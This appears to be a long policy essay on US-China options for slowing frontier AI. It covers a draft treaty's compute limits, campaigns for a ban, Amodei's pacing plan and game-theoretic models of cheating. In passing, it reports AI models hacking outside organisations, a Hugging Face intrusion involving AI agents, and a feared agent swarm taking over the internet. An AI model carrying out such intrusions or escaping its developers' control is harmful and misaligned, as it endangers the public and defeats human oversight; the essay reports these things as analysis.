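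Articles VIII and IX restrict research into better general-purpose training methods, training spread over many small sites, and more efficient AI chips. Each country would punish violations at home, while American and Chinese officials could interview researchers and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Article X protects whistleblowers, obliges the parties to offer them asylum, and allows up to 20 short-notice inspections a year in each country. But each inspection needs the Council's consensus. With only two members on the Council, either could block an inspection of its own territory, and the other would have to rely on its spies and satellites.

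Under Article XI, a party accused of a violation must explain itself within five days. If the Council finds a violation, it can demand that the party give up hardware, or call for sanctions. Countries that never joined would already be cut off from AI chips and the machines that make them. Under Article XII, if there is credible evidence of an attempt to build superintelligence, any party may, as a last resort, sabotage or bomb the facilities, even in a country that has not signed. The attacking party must explain the attack publicly and stop once the threat is over, and the other parties promise not to retaliate.

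Scher and colleagues cite the Israeli and American strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent. The strikes may be a fair guide to how the article would work against a weaker country, but it is hard to believe that China or the United States would accept a strike by the other on its own territory because it had once promised to.

Article XV lets a party withdraw on twelve months' notice, but it must spend that year giving up or disabling its large clusters and chipmaking equipment. Most arms control treaties let a state leave and then rearm, but a state leaving this one would lack the means to build what the treaty forbids and would still face attack if it tried. A government determined to race would probably refuse to give up its equipment. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that sanctions did not stop North Korea after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They mention stronger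 options, including switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's chips.

No article of the treaty specifies when the halt ends. The commentary suggests waiting until researchers have been solving alignment problems for years and agree that their methods would work on a superintelligence. It also suggests strong controls against misuse and a single, globally monitored project to build the system cautiously. This could take decades. Since the Council acts by consensus, either of its first two members could keep the halt in place after the other thought it safe to resume development.

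The commentary also describes a gradual route to the agreement, starting with joint declarations, secure channels between officials and advance notice of large training runs. The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed to in September 2026 resembles one of these early steps.

### Why the cutoff is sixteen chips

An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second at 16-bit precision, but it spends part of its time waiting for data. If each chip averages 40% of its full speed, an unregistered cluster of 16 would do 6.4×10^15 operations a second and could reach the monitoring threshold of 10^22 operations in about 18 days. Reaching the ban at 10^24 would take a hundred times as long, about five years. Scher and colleagues get 7.3 days and two years because they assume 50% use and 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the chip's speed.

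A much larger cutoff would give little protection. At the slower speed, 160 chips would reach 10^24 FLOP in six months, and 1,000 chips would reach it in one. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can probably find a site with 10,000 chips, but they are unsure about 1,000 and expect clusters below 100 to be quite difficult to find. Governments would therefore need sales records, compulsory reporting and informers to enforce a limit of sixteen. Very few hobbyists own sixteen chips, which are worth half a million dollars, but a lower limit would begin to affect hobbyists and would be even harder to enforce.

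The cutoff works less well against the retraining of existing models, which is limited to 10^23 FLOP. Sixteen chips would reach that limit in six months at the slower speed and in about ten weeks at the faster one. A group could thus take a powerful open-weight model and retrain it past the limit on hardware it never had to register. Scher and colleagues say the cutoff might have to fall to eight chips, but that would only double the time needed to reach the limit.

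### How earlier drafts differed

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed the same ceiling of 10^24 FLOP as the 2025 draft, with national regulation starting at 10^21. Miotti's treaty would also have banned possessing or using any model above the ceiling, which would have outlawed GPT-4 when millions of people were already using it. The 2025 draft lets existing models run, so a government could sign it without shutting down services that its citizens rely on.

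Miotti left most enforcement to later talks. Countries would report their own large chip sites and negotiate an inspection agency after joining. The treaty would take effect once any two countries ratified it, even if neither had AI companies, and a party could leave on six months' notice. Its only protection against better algorithms was a yearly conference that could lower the thresholds. The MIRI draft added the sixteen-chip rule, the research restrictions, the right to use force and the surrender of chips on withdrawal.

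*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a version between the two, accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. It already has the sixteen-chip cutoff but creates an International Superintelligence Agency for all parties. The agency's council has five seats for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected seats. A simple majority can order a short-notice inspection, so neither the United States nor China could block one alone, which would give both a reason to stay out. The November draft gives both countries a veto, which makes it weaker on paper but makes it somewhat easier to imagine them signing.

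### Campaigns for a ban

Campaigners ask for something much simpler. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and control it, and the public strongly supports going ahead. By June 2026 the institute had counted 134,015 signatures, including those of Susan Rice, a former national security adviser to President Obama, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump. People with such different politics can sign the statement partly because it doesn't specify who would inspect whom.

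Fortune (2026) reported in July that more than 125 British lawmakers backed a ControlAI campaign for the government to recognise superintelligence as a threat to national and global security. On 8 September, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to ban its development. Stan's (2026) *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* reports that three days later more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham, asking him to support the bill and seek an international agreement. The government declined to back the bill. ControlAI drafted it, and bills of this type very rarely become law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

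Burnham has since moved somewhat closer to the campaigners' position. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that he will use Britain's G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester compact" on AI at a summit in November 2027. He wants human control "at every level" of AI development, which falls well short of a ban.

The American campaign has produced a bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* (Wu, 2026) quotes Sanders urging candidates to start talking about the subject. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the House version would pause work on systems trained with at least 10^25 operations until a new federal department had its staff and safety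 rules in place. It would also ban superintelligence outright, with up to 20 years in prison for some reckless violations.

Both versions went to committee, and Sanders plans to revive the proposal in January, as TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reports. The bill sets a threshold ten times MIRI's ceiling and would leave Chinese developers free to continue. Passing it might still make an American offer to negotiate a halt more believable.

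### Objections and replies

A halt lasting decades would deprive people of whatever better AI could have brought them, including new medicines. Scher and colleagues accept this loss but try to reduce it by keeping existing models in use and encouraging specialised work on diagnosis, drug discovery and climate modelling. The loss also depends on when the halt begins. If governments waited longer, they could keep more capable models, but those models would also be more dangerous.

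Scher and colleagues doubt that it would be enough to keep building and invest in defences, as societies do with most dangerous technologies, because some attacks take far fewer resources to carry out than to prevent. Biological weapons may be one example. Even where defence eventually wins, as it might in computer security, attackers could get the new tools before defenders had repaired their systems.

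Better algorithms would weaken any limit on compute. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a developer two years from now could do with 10^24 FLOP what takes 9×10^24 today. To give the same protection, the sixteen-chip cutoff would have to shrink within three years to about half a chip, which is not much more powerful than a high-end home computer. A single discovery can also bring years of progress at once. The same researchers estimate that the transformer (the design behind most current language models) cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven. The draft therefore restricts research into better algorithms, and monitoring medium-sized training runs would help reveal any progress that happened anyway.

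Restricting AI research means policing what people study, publish and teach, which Scher and colleagues agree is normally a bad idea. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff and that probably a few hundred of these are critical. Governments already keep some nuclear research secret, and after the Cold War an international centre paid Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful work. The nuclear comparison is imperfect, because governments held most of the bomb's secrets from the start, while much of the knowledge needed to train an AI model is already public. The US Supreme Court has also never ruled on whether the law that makes nuclear weapons information secret by default violates free speech.

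A newer problem is that AI models now do some of the research. Scher and colleagues judged that the models of August 2025 were not obviously able to do much to advance AI by themselves. They warned that once models could automate much of the work, an agreement would have to control what models do as well as how developers train them. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that this point is close or has already passed. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues believed their rules would be technically sufficient if adopted immediately. An agreement signed today would probably also have to closely supervise the work that existing models do on permitted chips, which would be harder and more intrusive.

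A government that tracks chips, computing and researchers could use the same powers against its critics. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is more dangerous, because a company that managed to control a superintelligence might give between one and ten people unmatched power. They would limit abuse through narrow legal powers, transparency and oversight by several countries. This is one of their weaker replies, because they give a reason to fear the race but do not explain who would restrain a government that already controls its courts and press, and asylum helps only people who manage to leave. Other countries might also object to a system in which Washington and Beijing decide who may own a large cluster.

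Many American officials would object above all to losing their country's advantage, and Scher and colleagues concede that the agreement "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI". The loss might be smaller than that sounds, because the United States would keep its existing models and most of the world's AI chips, and Chinese developers could not catch up by training larger models. These terms may give China a reason to refuse.

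But America would give up the chance to turn those chips into something better, and Chinese inspectors could veto even medium-sized training runs in American data centres. A government that expects to control what it builds would see this as a large sacrifice for little return. Trump is unlikely to make it. According to the Associated Press, he wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. A government that shared the drafters' fears, however, would believe it was giving up a lead it could never use safely.

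## The case for keeping the lead and negotiating from it

Dario Amodei thinks careful developers can keep powerful AI under control. If so, it matters a great deal which country builds a superintelligence, whereas it would hardly matter if nobody could control one. He wants the United States to stay ahead of China, use part of its lead to slow down and make models safer, and negotiate with Beijing while it is ahead. The Trump administration also wants to keep the lead but rejects slowing down.

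### What a lead would buy

Amodei (2025) urged the incoming Trump administration to secure a "historic advantage" in AI through faster development and strong export controls. His company, Anthropic, made the argument most fully in *2028* (2026), a policy paper published on 14 May, while American and Chinese delegations were meeting in Beijing.

The main danger described in the paper is repression. Authoritarian governments have always needed many people to watch and punish everyone else, which limits how much they can repress. AI could do much of that work. In Xinjiang, Chinese security agencies already use facial recognition and biometric data on a scale that human officers could not manage, and China sells similar tools to other governments.

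A lead also protects democracies from coercion, and computer security is the clearest case. Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model to selected organisations in April, and the makers of Firefox used it to fix more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. If a Chinese company had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used the same bugs to break into American infrastructure before anyone fixed them. Even a few months' lead gives defenders time to fix their systems.

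Anthropic argues that a lead helps safety too. Companies level with their rivals are tempted to skip tests to release first, and their governments hesitate to regulate them. A country well ahead can take more care. It can also spread its own standards, because other countries will build on its models. Anthropic also expects Beijing to take American safety proposals more seriously if the gap is large.

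The paper gives some evidence that Chinese developers are less careful. Only three of the 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety test results by 2025. When CAISI applied a common trick for getting round safeguards, one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. But these figures mostly concern misuse by people, and are weak evidence of whether a model would escape its developer's control. American companies have also had trouble controlling their models. Anthropic has disclosed four hacks of outside organisations by its own models, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*.

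### Anthropic's two versions of 2028

Anthropic expects AI with the abilities of a "country of geniuses in a data center" by about 2028. Its paper describes two ways the competition might stand by then.

| | A commanding American lead | Near parity |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Washington closes off smuggling and the use of overseas data centres; Chinese chipmakers stay years behind | Both routes stay open, and Washington loosens its controls |
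| Distillation | Governments and companies disrupt it | It continues on a large scale |
| Gap between the best models | 12–24 months and growing | A few months |
| Use of AI | American models run much of the world economy | China adopts AI faster at home and sells cheap systems abroad |
| Outcome | Democracies set the rules and gain leverage over Beijing | Democracies have no security advantage from AI |

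Both scenarios assume that China stays close mainly through access to American chips and models. Anthropic doesn't deny that Chinese researchers are inventive, but argues that better algorithms come from experiments, which need chips. The country with more chips therefore finds more improvements, and its models then help build their successors.

The paper includes no scenario in which Washington tightens its controls and China catches up anyway, and none in which an American company leads by two years and loses control of its model. The comparison is less useful to readers who think either is likely.

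### Amodei's plan for pacing

The May paper called for a bigger lead and proposed no slowdown, but by September Amodei wanted both a bigger lead and a slowdown. Amodei writes that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time could hardly deceive anyone or act on their own. Studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. The speed-up in AI research and the break-in at Hugging Face changed his mind. He fears that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the whole internet through a network of hijacked computers.

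His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Outside experts work inside each company with desks, badges and laptops, much as some bank supervisors do. They check how the company trains its models as well as the finished products, and they report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this without waiting for others.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. They would need government help, since competitors who agree to hold back may be breaking antitrust law.
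3. **Coordination with authoritarian states.** The United States and its allies seek agreements with China, as far as they can verify them.

The second step still lacks a unit of measurement. Leicht and Singer point out in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (2026) that the industry has not agreed whether pacing should limit what models can do, how much compute goes into them, or how a company divides its resources between research and serving customers.

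Amodei would start with narrow deals with China, such as a ban on AI help with biological weapons and compulsory testing before release. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement could come later. He thinks a full global pause is unlikely because it would be hard to verify. In the meantime, he would keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China and crack down on theft and unauthorised distillation. He argues that widening the lead over three to five years would give both sides more room to negotiate.

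The plan's central condition is that democracies may slow down only by as much as they are ahead, so that any slowdown is "limited by the lead" (quoted in Shultz, 2026, *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*). If they slow down more than that, Amodei expects Chinese projects to pull ahead. Those projects might then lose control of their AI, or keep control and dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. He worries the same could happen if China secretly broke a treaty.

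*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines American legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. Amodei still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi asks whether Amodei would support a pause that China joined, which the essay leaves unclear. thezvi also reports that evaluators are getting less than the promised employee-like access, partly because companies want to protect their trade secrets.

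### The other company heads, and Anthropic's own interest

Among Amodei's rivals, Altman received the September essay most warmly. Hassabis called the direction correct but said the "details need working through". Musk wrote "Dario is right", but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he thought research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Doing so would protect against misuse by customers but would do nothing about a model that speeds up research or escapes while it is still inside the company.

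Anthropic had money at stake. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) observes that the company was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown agreed then could protect its position, and restrictions on chips and distillation would hold back its Chinese competitors. An opinion article in The Daily Wire accuses the company of using real dangers to justify rules that would cement its dominance. David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council of science advisers, suspects a different motive, saying in WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) that AI companies face "massive product-liability exposure" if their products enable a damaging cyberattack.

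Anthropic has also given up business for its position. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for the company, said it refuses to serve majority Chinese-owned firms anywhere in the world. And a slowdown would cost the market leader sales. Anthropic's interests are a good reason to check its estimates of the Chinese threat against other people's, but they don't all favor the same policy.

### The government's version: a lead without brakes

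Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in May that it was "of utmost importance" to keep the lead, and that the lead was the reason Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails at all (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). In June he said that America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead, according to *US is ‘superhero’, China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest, American officials warn* (2026), an article on the website of the Office of Senator Jim Banks.

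In September, Trump said that winning the AI race would help address the risks and that the warnings were about "things that won't happen", according to Associated Press' *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson warned that China would overtake the United States during a moratorium. Sacks said that company heads who were frightened by their own models should "go ahead" and slow down, and stop pretending to need anyone's permission.

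A serious argument for keeping the lead is that if the danger is exaggerated, a slowdown gives away a real advantage for nothing, while a government that stays ahead can still regulate later. But that regulation may come too late if models improve as fast as METR found at Anthropic. Sacks's advice also leaves each company to bear the disadvantages of caution alone.

Officials disagree about the size of the lead they are protecting. After the September summit, Trump put it at "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", according to CBS News. Sacks has said six to nine months, so that "every month counts". 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* quotes this remark as the logic of the race. The published estimates are closer to Sacks's. Trump's figure better supports slowing down, because a country eighteen months ahead could spend a year on safety and still be in front.

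### How a better model becomes power

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei skips several steps between having a better model and dominating other countries. To field a fleet of drones, a country whose model scores higher on tests still has to find the minerals, build the factories, train the operators and get the equipment to the war. One country could have the best model while the other has AI working in more of its factories and vehicles. Bauschard would therefore ask about particular capabilities: whether one side can attack in a way the other cannot detect or repair, whether it can do so at scale, and whether the advantage will outlast the next model release.

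Anthropic's paper treats domestic adoption, sales abroad and political stability as separate contests, and grants that China could make up for weaker models by using them faster and more widely. But it argues that a government could start using some new abilities within weeks. That is plausible for hacking, which needs little beyond software and computers, but much less so for drones. The case for a lead is therefore strongest in cyber conflict. Where power depends on factories, a few months' lead in models probably matters less, so it would also be less alarming if China gained one.

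Another of Bauschard's objections is harder to answer. Amodei warns that AI may escape human control, but when he discusses China, he imagines it obeying whichever government owns it. Amodei can reply that both dangers are real and that he is planning for each. But his plan still has to work if AI is hard to control, and in that case an American lead helps only if the Americans use it to slow down.

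### Whether a lead can be spent on safety

The extra year or two that Amodei wants would just fit within the 12–24 month lead in Anthropic's favourable scenario. But using all of that lead would leave the two countries level when their models are most dangerous, in the neck-and-neck race that the paper warns against. To finish six months ahead, the United States could use only six to eighteen months of its lead.

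The timing also fits poorly with Amodei's forecasts. He fears a catastrophic swarm within a year, and his company expects transformative AI by 2028. Three to five years of widening the lead would end between 2029 and 2031. If his forecasts are right, serious bargaining with China would begin after the period that worries him most. He can answer that evaluators and narrow agreements can start now, and he has welcomed the new incident channel. But the speed limit, which would do most to slow a Chinese project, would still come last.

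ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* is more hopeful, arguing that if American companies slowed down, Chinese progress would slow too because there would be less to copy. Chinese companies save effort by distilling American models, buying training materials once they are cheaper, and copying methods that others have already tested. ChinaTalk estimates that they trail American companies by six or seven months and would trail by 13 or 14 without this help.

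On those figures, a leader that slows down has about twice as much time as the visible gap suggests, though the estimate is rough, because the follower would have to close the last part of the gap on its own. Blocking distillation would keep China further behind in the meantime, but it might not delay by much the date when China could take the lead. China also appears to be closest in coding, the skill most useful for automating AI research, and if its models could do that research, it would depend less on the leader's work.

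### Whether China would negotiate from behind

Amodei's language may put off the government he hopes to bargain with. Shultz objects that he implies, without evidence, that people in China are unconcerned about losing control of AI. Falcucci, in *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, cites a study that found negative descriptions of an adversary make the public less willing to cooperate against common threats. He suggests talking about what both sides could lose, as in the Cold War arms talks. Thezvi supports export controls but also objects to the adversarial tone of an earlier Amodei essay in the review *On The Adolescence of Technology*.

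Global Times' *Targeting China's AI* criticizes the plan's order of events, in which the United States first cuts China off to widen the gap and then offers terms, so a more polite approach would not remove the problem. A lead large enough to give Washington leverage may also frighten Beijing into acting before the lead grows. Bauschard cites a 2025 warning by FP Analytics that Chinese leaders who thought American companies were close to human-level AI might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort.

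Defenders of the plan can point out that Trump and Xi agreed on the incident channel two weeks after the essay appeared, with the export controls still in place. That shows harsh words and restrictions do not rule out a small agreement. A speed limit would require far more of China, because it would have to slow its own research while the United States kept its advantage in chips. Singer thinks Beijing could drop its refusal to slow down as Chinese companies see evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models, which could happen whatever the size of the American lead.

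## The case for a mutual slowdown, and what it takes for both sides to sign

Some people want AI development to continue at a pace that the United States and China agree on and can each verify. This is milder than a halt, since companies could still release better models. The United States, as the leader, would have to concede more than under Amodei's three steps, because his plan keeps China behind until a broad agreement at the end. China would have to sign a mutual slowdown early, so the terms must suit a government that is currently in second place.

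### What the employees of AI companies asked for

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face intrusion, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind. *Anthropic CEO, tech leaders signal ‘real AI risk’* (Financial Express) soon reported 1,293 signatories, and Leicht and Singer put the number at nearly 1,400 in mid-September.

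The employees' one request was for the US government to back international work on technical and political tools that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". These tools would give governments and companies the option to gain time later. The statement includes no request for a slowdown, proposes no speed limit, and does not mention China. It also covers only automated development, in which AI systems do much of the research.

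The employees turned to a government because, they wrote, competition puts every company and country under pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody yet has the means to slow the whole frontier at once. Ilya Sutskever, who heads Safe Superintelligence Inc., commented that the idea "works only if it is done internationally" and that a bad version could make things worse. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved.

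The companies responded warmly but vaguely. CNA's *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks* reports that OpenAI believes the world may need to pace AI "at some point in the future", and that Anthropic said its own research pointed to the need for such tools. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, warned before the September summit that important groups might not engage with the idea until Washington or Beijing said it was at least possible.

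Even if companies within one country are willing to slow down, someone has to check that they comply. Leicht and Singer mention government agencies and inspections by rival companies as alternatives to Amodei's embedded evaluators. Leicht adds that the government would have to write the companies' consensus into law, because almost as much risk remains if even one major developer stays out. This problem is worse between countries, since no legislature can bind both.

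### When the leader gains from signing

An example with invented numbers shows what the leading country has to weigh. Suppose an AI catastrophe would do each country 100 units of harm. The risk of a catastrophe is 10% if both countries race and 4% if both slow down. Lasting dominance over the other country is worth 20 units, and neither country gains it while both keep the agreement.

The leader's expected loss from catastrophe is then 10 if it races and 4 if it paces, so the agreement saves it 6. In return, the leader gives up its chance of lasting dominance. Since dominance is worth 20, a 30% chance of it is worth 6, and the leader gains from signing only if its chance is below 30%. At 20%, it gives up an expected 4 to save 6 and should sign, but at 50% it gives up 10 and should refuse.

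The threshold concerns a lasting advantage, so people who agree about the danger and the size of the present lead can still disagree about a deal. After the Chinese company DeepSeek matched recent American reasoning models, the law and philosophy scholars Goldstein and Salib (2025) argued in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* that the rational American response was collaboration. Trump draws the opposite conclusion. In September, after ruling out a slowdown, he told reporters that "we're leading China by a lot and we're going to keep it that way", according to CBS News.

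### When cheating pays

A country that has signed can still race in secret. Suppose a secret project that goes undetected has a 50% chance of winning dominance, which makes it worth 10 on average. If the other side detects it, the project ends and the country loses 15, for example through lost trade.

With a 20% chance of detection, a side that cheats expects to gain 8 (80% of 10) and lose 3 (20% of 15), so it comes out ahead. With a 60% chance, it expects to gain 4 and lose 9. The expected gain and loss are equal at 40%, and above that cheating leaves it worse off.

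Weak inspections can also keep an honest government from signing. Suppose the leader has only a 10% chance of lasting dominance, so that racing gives it an overall loss of 8. It would like to sign, since its loss from pacing is only 4. But if it expects the follower to cheat with a 20% chance of detection, and it would lose 20 if the follower became dominant, the agreement adds an average loss of 8. Its total loss is then 12, so it would rather race.

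When each country benefits from cheating whatever the other does, game theorists call the situation a prisoner's dilemma, and both countries end up racing. When each would keep its word if it expected the other to, they call it a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a rabbit alone. An essay in Fortune (2026) argues that AI competition is more like a stag hunt than a race, and counts avoiding dangerous mistakes among the benefits of cooperation. The example is a stag hunt only if the leader's chance of lasting dominance is below 30% and the chance of detection is above 40%. The Center for American Progress argues that a deal requires mutual self-interest, not mutual trust. This fits the example, since neither government has to think the other honest if it can see that the other would not benefit from cheating.

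The thresholds move a good deal when the assumptions change.

| Assumption changed | Leader should sign if its chance of lasting dominance is | Cheating stops paying when the chance of detection is |
|---|---|---|
| None | Below 30% | Above 40% |
| Dominance is worth 60 instead of 20 | Below 10% | Above 67% |
| Racing carries a 30% risk instead of 10% | At any level | Above 40% |
| Pacing carries an 8% risk instead of 4% | Below 10% | Above 40% |
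| The penalty is 30 instead of 15 | Below 30% | Above 25% |
| The victim imposes the penalty only half the time | Below 30% | Above 57% |

The belief that whoever wins AI wins everything makes the leader less willing to sign an agreement and both countries more willing to cheat on it. Fear of a catastrophe makes the leader more willing to sign, but it does little to deter cheating unless the cheating country also fears that its own project could cause one. If an undetected project raised the shared risk from 4% to 7%, cheating would stop being worthwhile at a detection rate of about 32%.

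The example leaves out the benefits of faster AI. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) reports that after the Shenzhen summit Trump said he was open to reasonable rules, but not to ones that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". If the leader would lose 3 from slowing down, through lower growth and delayed medicines, it should sign only if its chance of dominance were below 15%. Fear of the other side makes signing more attractive. If racing also gave China a 10% chance of dominance, and that outcome meant a loss of 20 for the United States, the threshold would rise from 30% to 40%.

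It also treats each country as one person with one set of beliefs. In practice, a company may profit from racing while everyone shares the danger, and a president may leave office before the benefits of restraint arrive. Nobody has measured the risks of racing or pacing, and a government that thinks a slower pace would not make AI safer has nothing to gain from a deal. But for governments that expect pacing to help, the decision depends mainly on whether leads last and whether inspectors would detect cheating.

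### What the follower would give up

A deal would also make the follower safer from a catastrophe and remove the danger that the leader comes to dominate it. But if the deal freezes the ranking, the follower loses its chance to catch up. That loss may be large even if the follower never wanted to dominate anyone, because it would have to rely on the leader's restraint for as long as the deal lasts.

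The size of this loss depends on the kind of limit. Suppose China is eight months behind and both countries agree to work at half their normal speed. The difference in capability would stay the same, but China would need sixteen months to cover it. If they instead agreed to a ceiling on capability that started at the American level and rose at half the normal speed, China could work at full speed until it reached the ceiling sixteen months later. The United States would then lose its lead, which its government says it will not accept. Negotiators would therefore have to decide how much catching up to allow before they could settle on a pace.

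The Chinese government has not said what terms it would accept. Its first reaction to Amodei's September essay was hostile. The Los Angeles Times article *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China’s AI development* (2026) quotes Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, as saying on 14 September that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. Since the essay also called for keeping advanced chips from China, Guo may have objected more to that than to the proposed slowdown.

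Guo's answer the next day, to a broader question about the calls for a slowdown, was milder, though neither answer, as reported, accepted a limit on pace. Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026) reports him saying that the speed of AI development made it more important to strengthen safeguards promptly "to prevent it from getting out of control". He wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for AI governance and said that no country or company could find effective solutions alone. He also pointed to a new version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, with an updated classification of risks.

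The two governments' leaders sound closer. Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that their countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to the Chinese state account in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Trump said afterwards that both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", as Frudd reports. Both remarks are compatible with a modest agreement on testing, though neither commits anyone to slow down.

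Beijing is concerned about AI safety, but it also demands access to the technology. *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on July 16, 2026* (2026) records China's opposition to "technological blockade" and to drawing ideological lines in AI. At the BRICS summit of large emerging economies in September, Xi offered to set up an open-source AI community for its members, according to *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on September 14, 2026* (2026). A deal that restricted the release of model weights would conflict with that offer, even if it placed no limits on what China could train.

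Some Chinese experts are more suspicious of arms control in private than their government's appeals for cooperation suggest. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, an American visitor recalls telling a counterpart in Beijing that Washington and Moscow spent more than a decade building nuclear coordination after the Cuban Missile Crisis. The counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." One remark is weak evidence of official policy, but it suggests that some in Beijing may see an agreement as something a weaker power signs before it loses.

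In the Los Angeles Times article, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, a research and cultural organisation, raises a practical objection by asking what cooperation on safety would look like while the United States restricts China's access to the most advanced computing power. She thinks each country mainly wants to stop the other from gaining a chokepoint over its technology. Inspections alone would not remove that fear, because they can show whether China is complying but cannot guarantee that the United States will keep selling it chips.

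Military competition gives China another reason to hesitate. In VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, says that China's army has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. Liao wants the two governments to define which decisions humans must make, because commanders under pressure may otherwise come to rely on a machine's recommendations. The same pressure would affect a slowdown, since an army that expects to win by acting faster will be reluctant to let a rival inspect or hold back the models it depends on for speed.

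### Throttling as a bargaining tool

If China won't sign because it hopes to catch up, the United States could try to make catching up less likely. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argue that China will not agree to a pacing deal that puts it permanently in second place, and that Washington must therefore be prepared to threaten throttling to get a mutual deal. Throttling means cutting off the trade that a rival's AI industry depends on. The most obvious targets are American chips and the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad.

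A threat makes refusal worse for China without making the deal better. If the deal would keep China in second place permanently, China would have to choose between accepting that and falling further behind, and it might prefer to retaliate. So the threat is more likely to work alongside terms that let China catch up under a shared ceiling, or that give it reliable access to chips for permitted uses.

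The threat also changes the leader's incentives. In the invented example, suppose throttling raised the American chance of lasting dominance from 20% to 40%. China would have more reason to sign, but the United States would now do better by racing. Chinese negotiators could see this, and they might doubt that Washington would lift the restrictions once it began to benefit from them. So Washington would have to spell out in advance which restrictions it would lift, and when.

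Washington already has much to threaten or offer. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a 132-page rule that restricts chip exports to five countries and caps the computing power that Chinese firms may rent in overseas data centres. ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* estimates that such rentals supply two-fifths of China's AI compute. Washington also controls direct sales, and approved shipments of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026).

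But the administration has not used the controls to bargain over pace. During the September summit, its trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said that the American side had taken all export controls that are national security issues "off the table", according to The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026). The November rule came out hours before Trump's delegation left for Asia, and the Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026) describes it as strengthening Treasury Secretary Bessent's position in the talks. The Shenzhen summit then produced the understanding on military decisions but no limit on pace. Since nobody is known to have offered to relax the rule in exchange for a slowdown, this outcome is weak evidence about whether Goldstein and Salib's approach would work.

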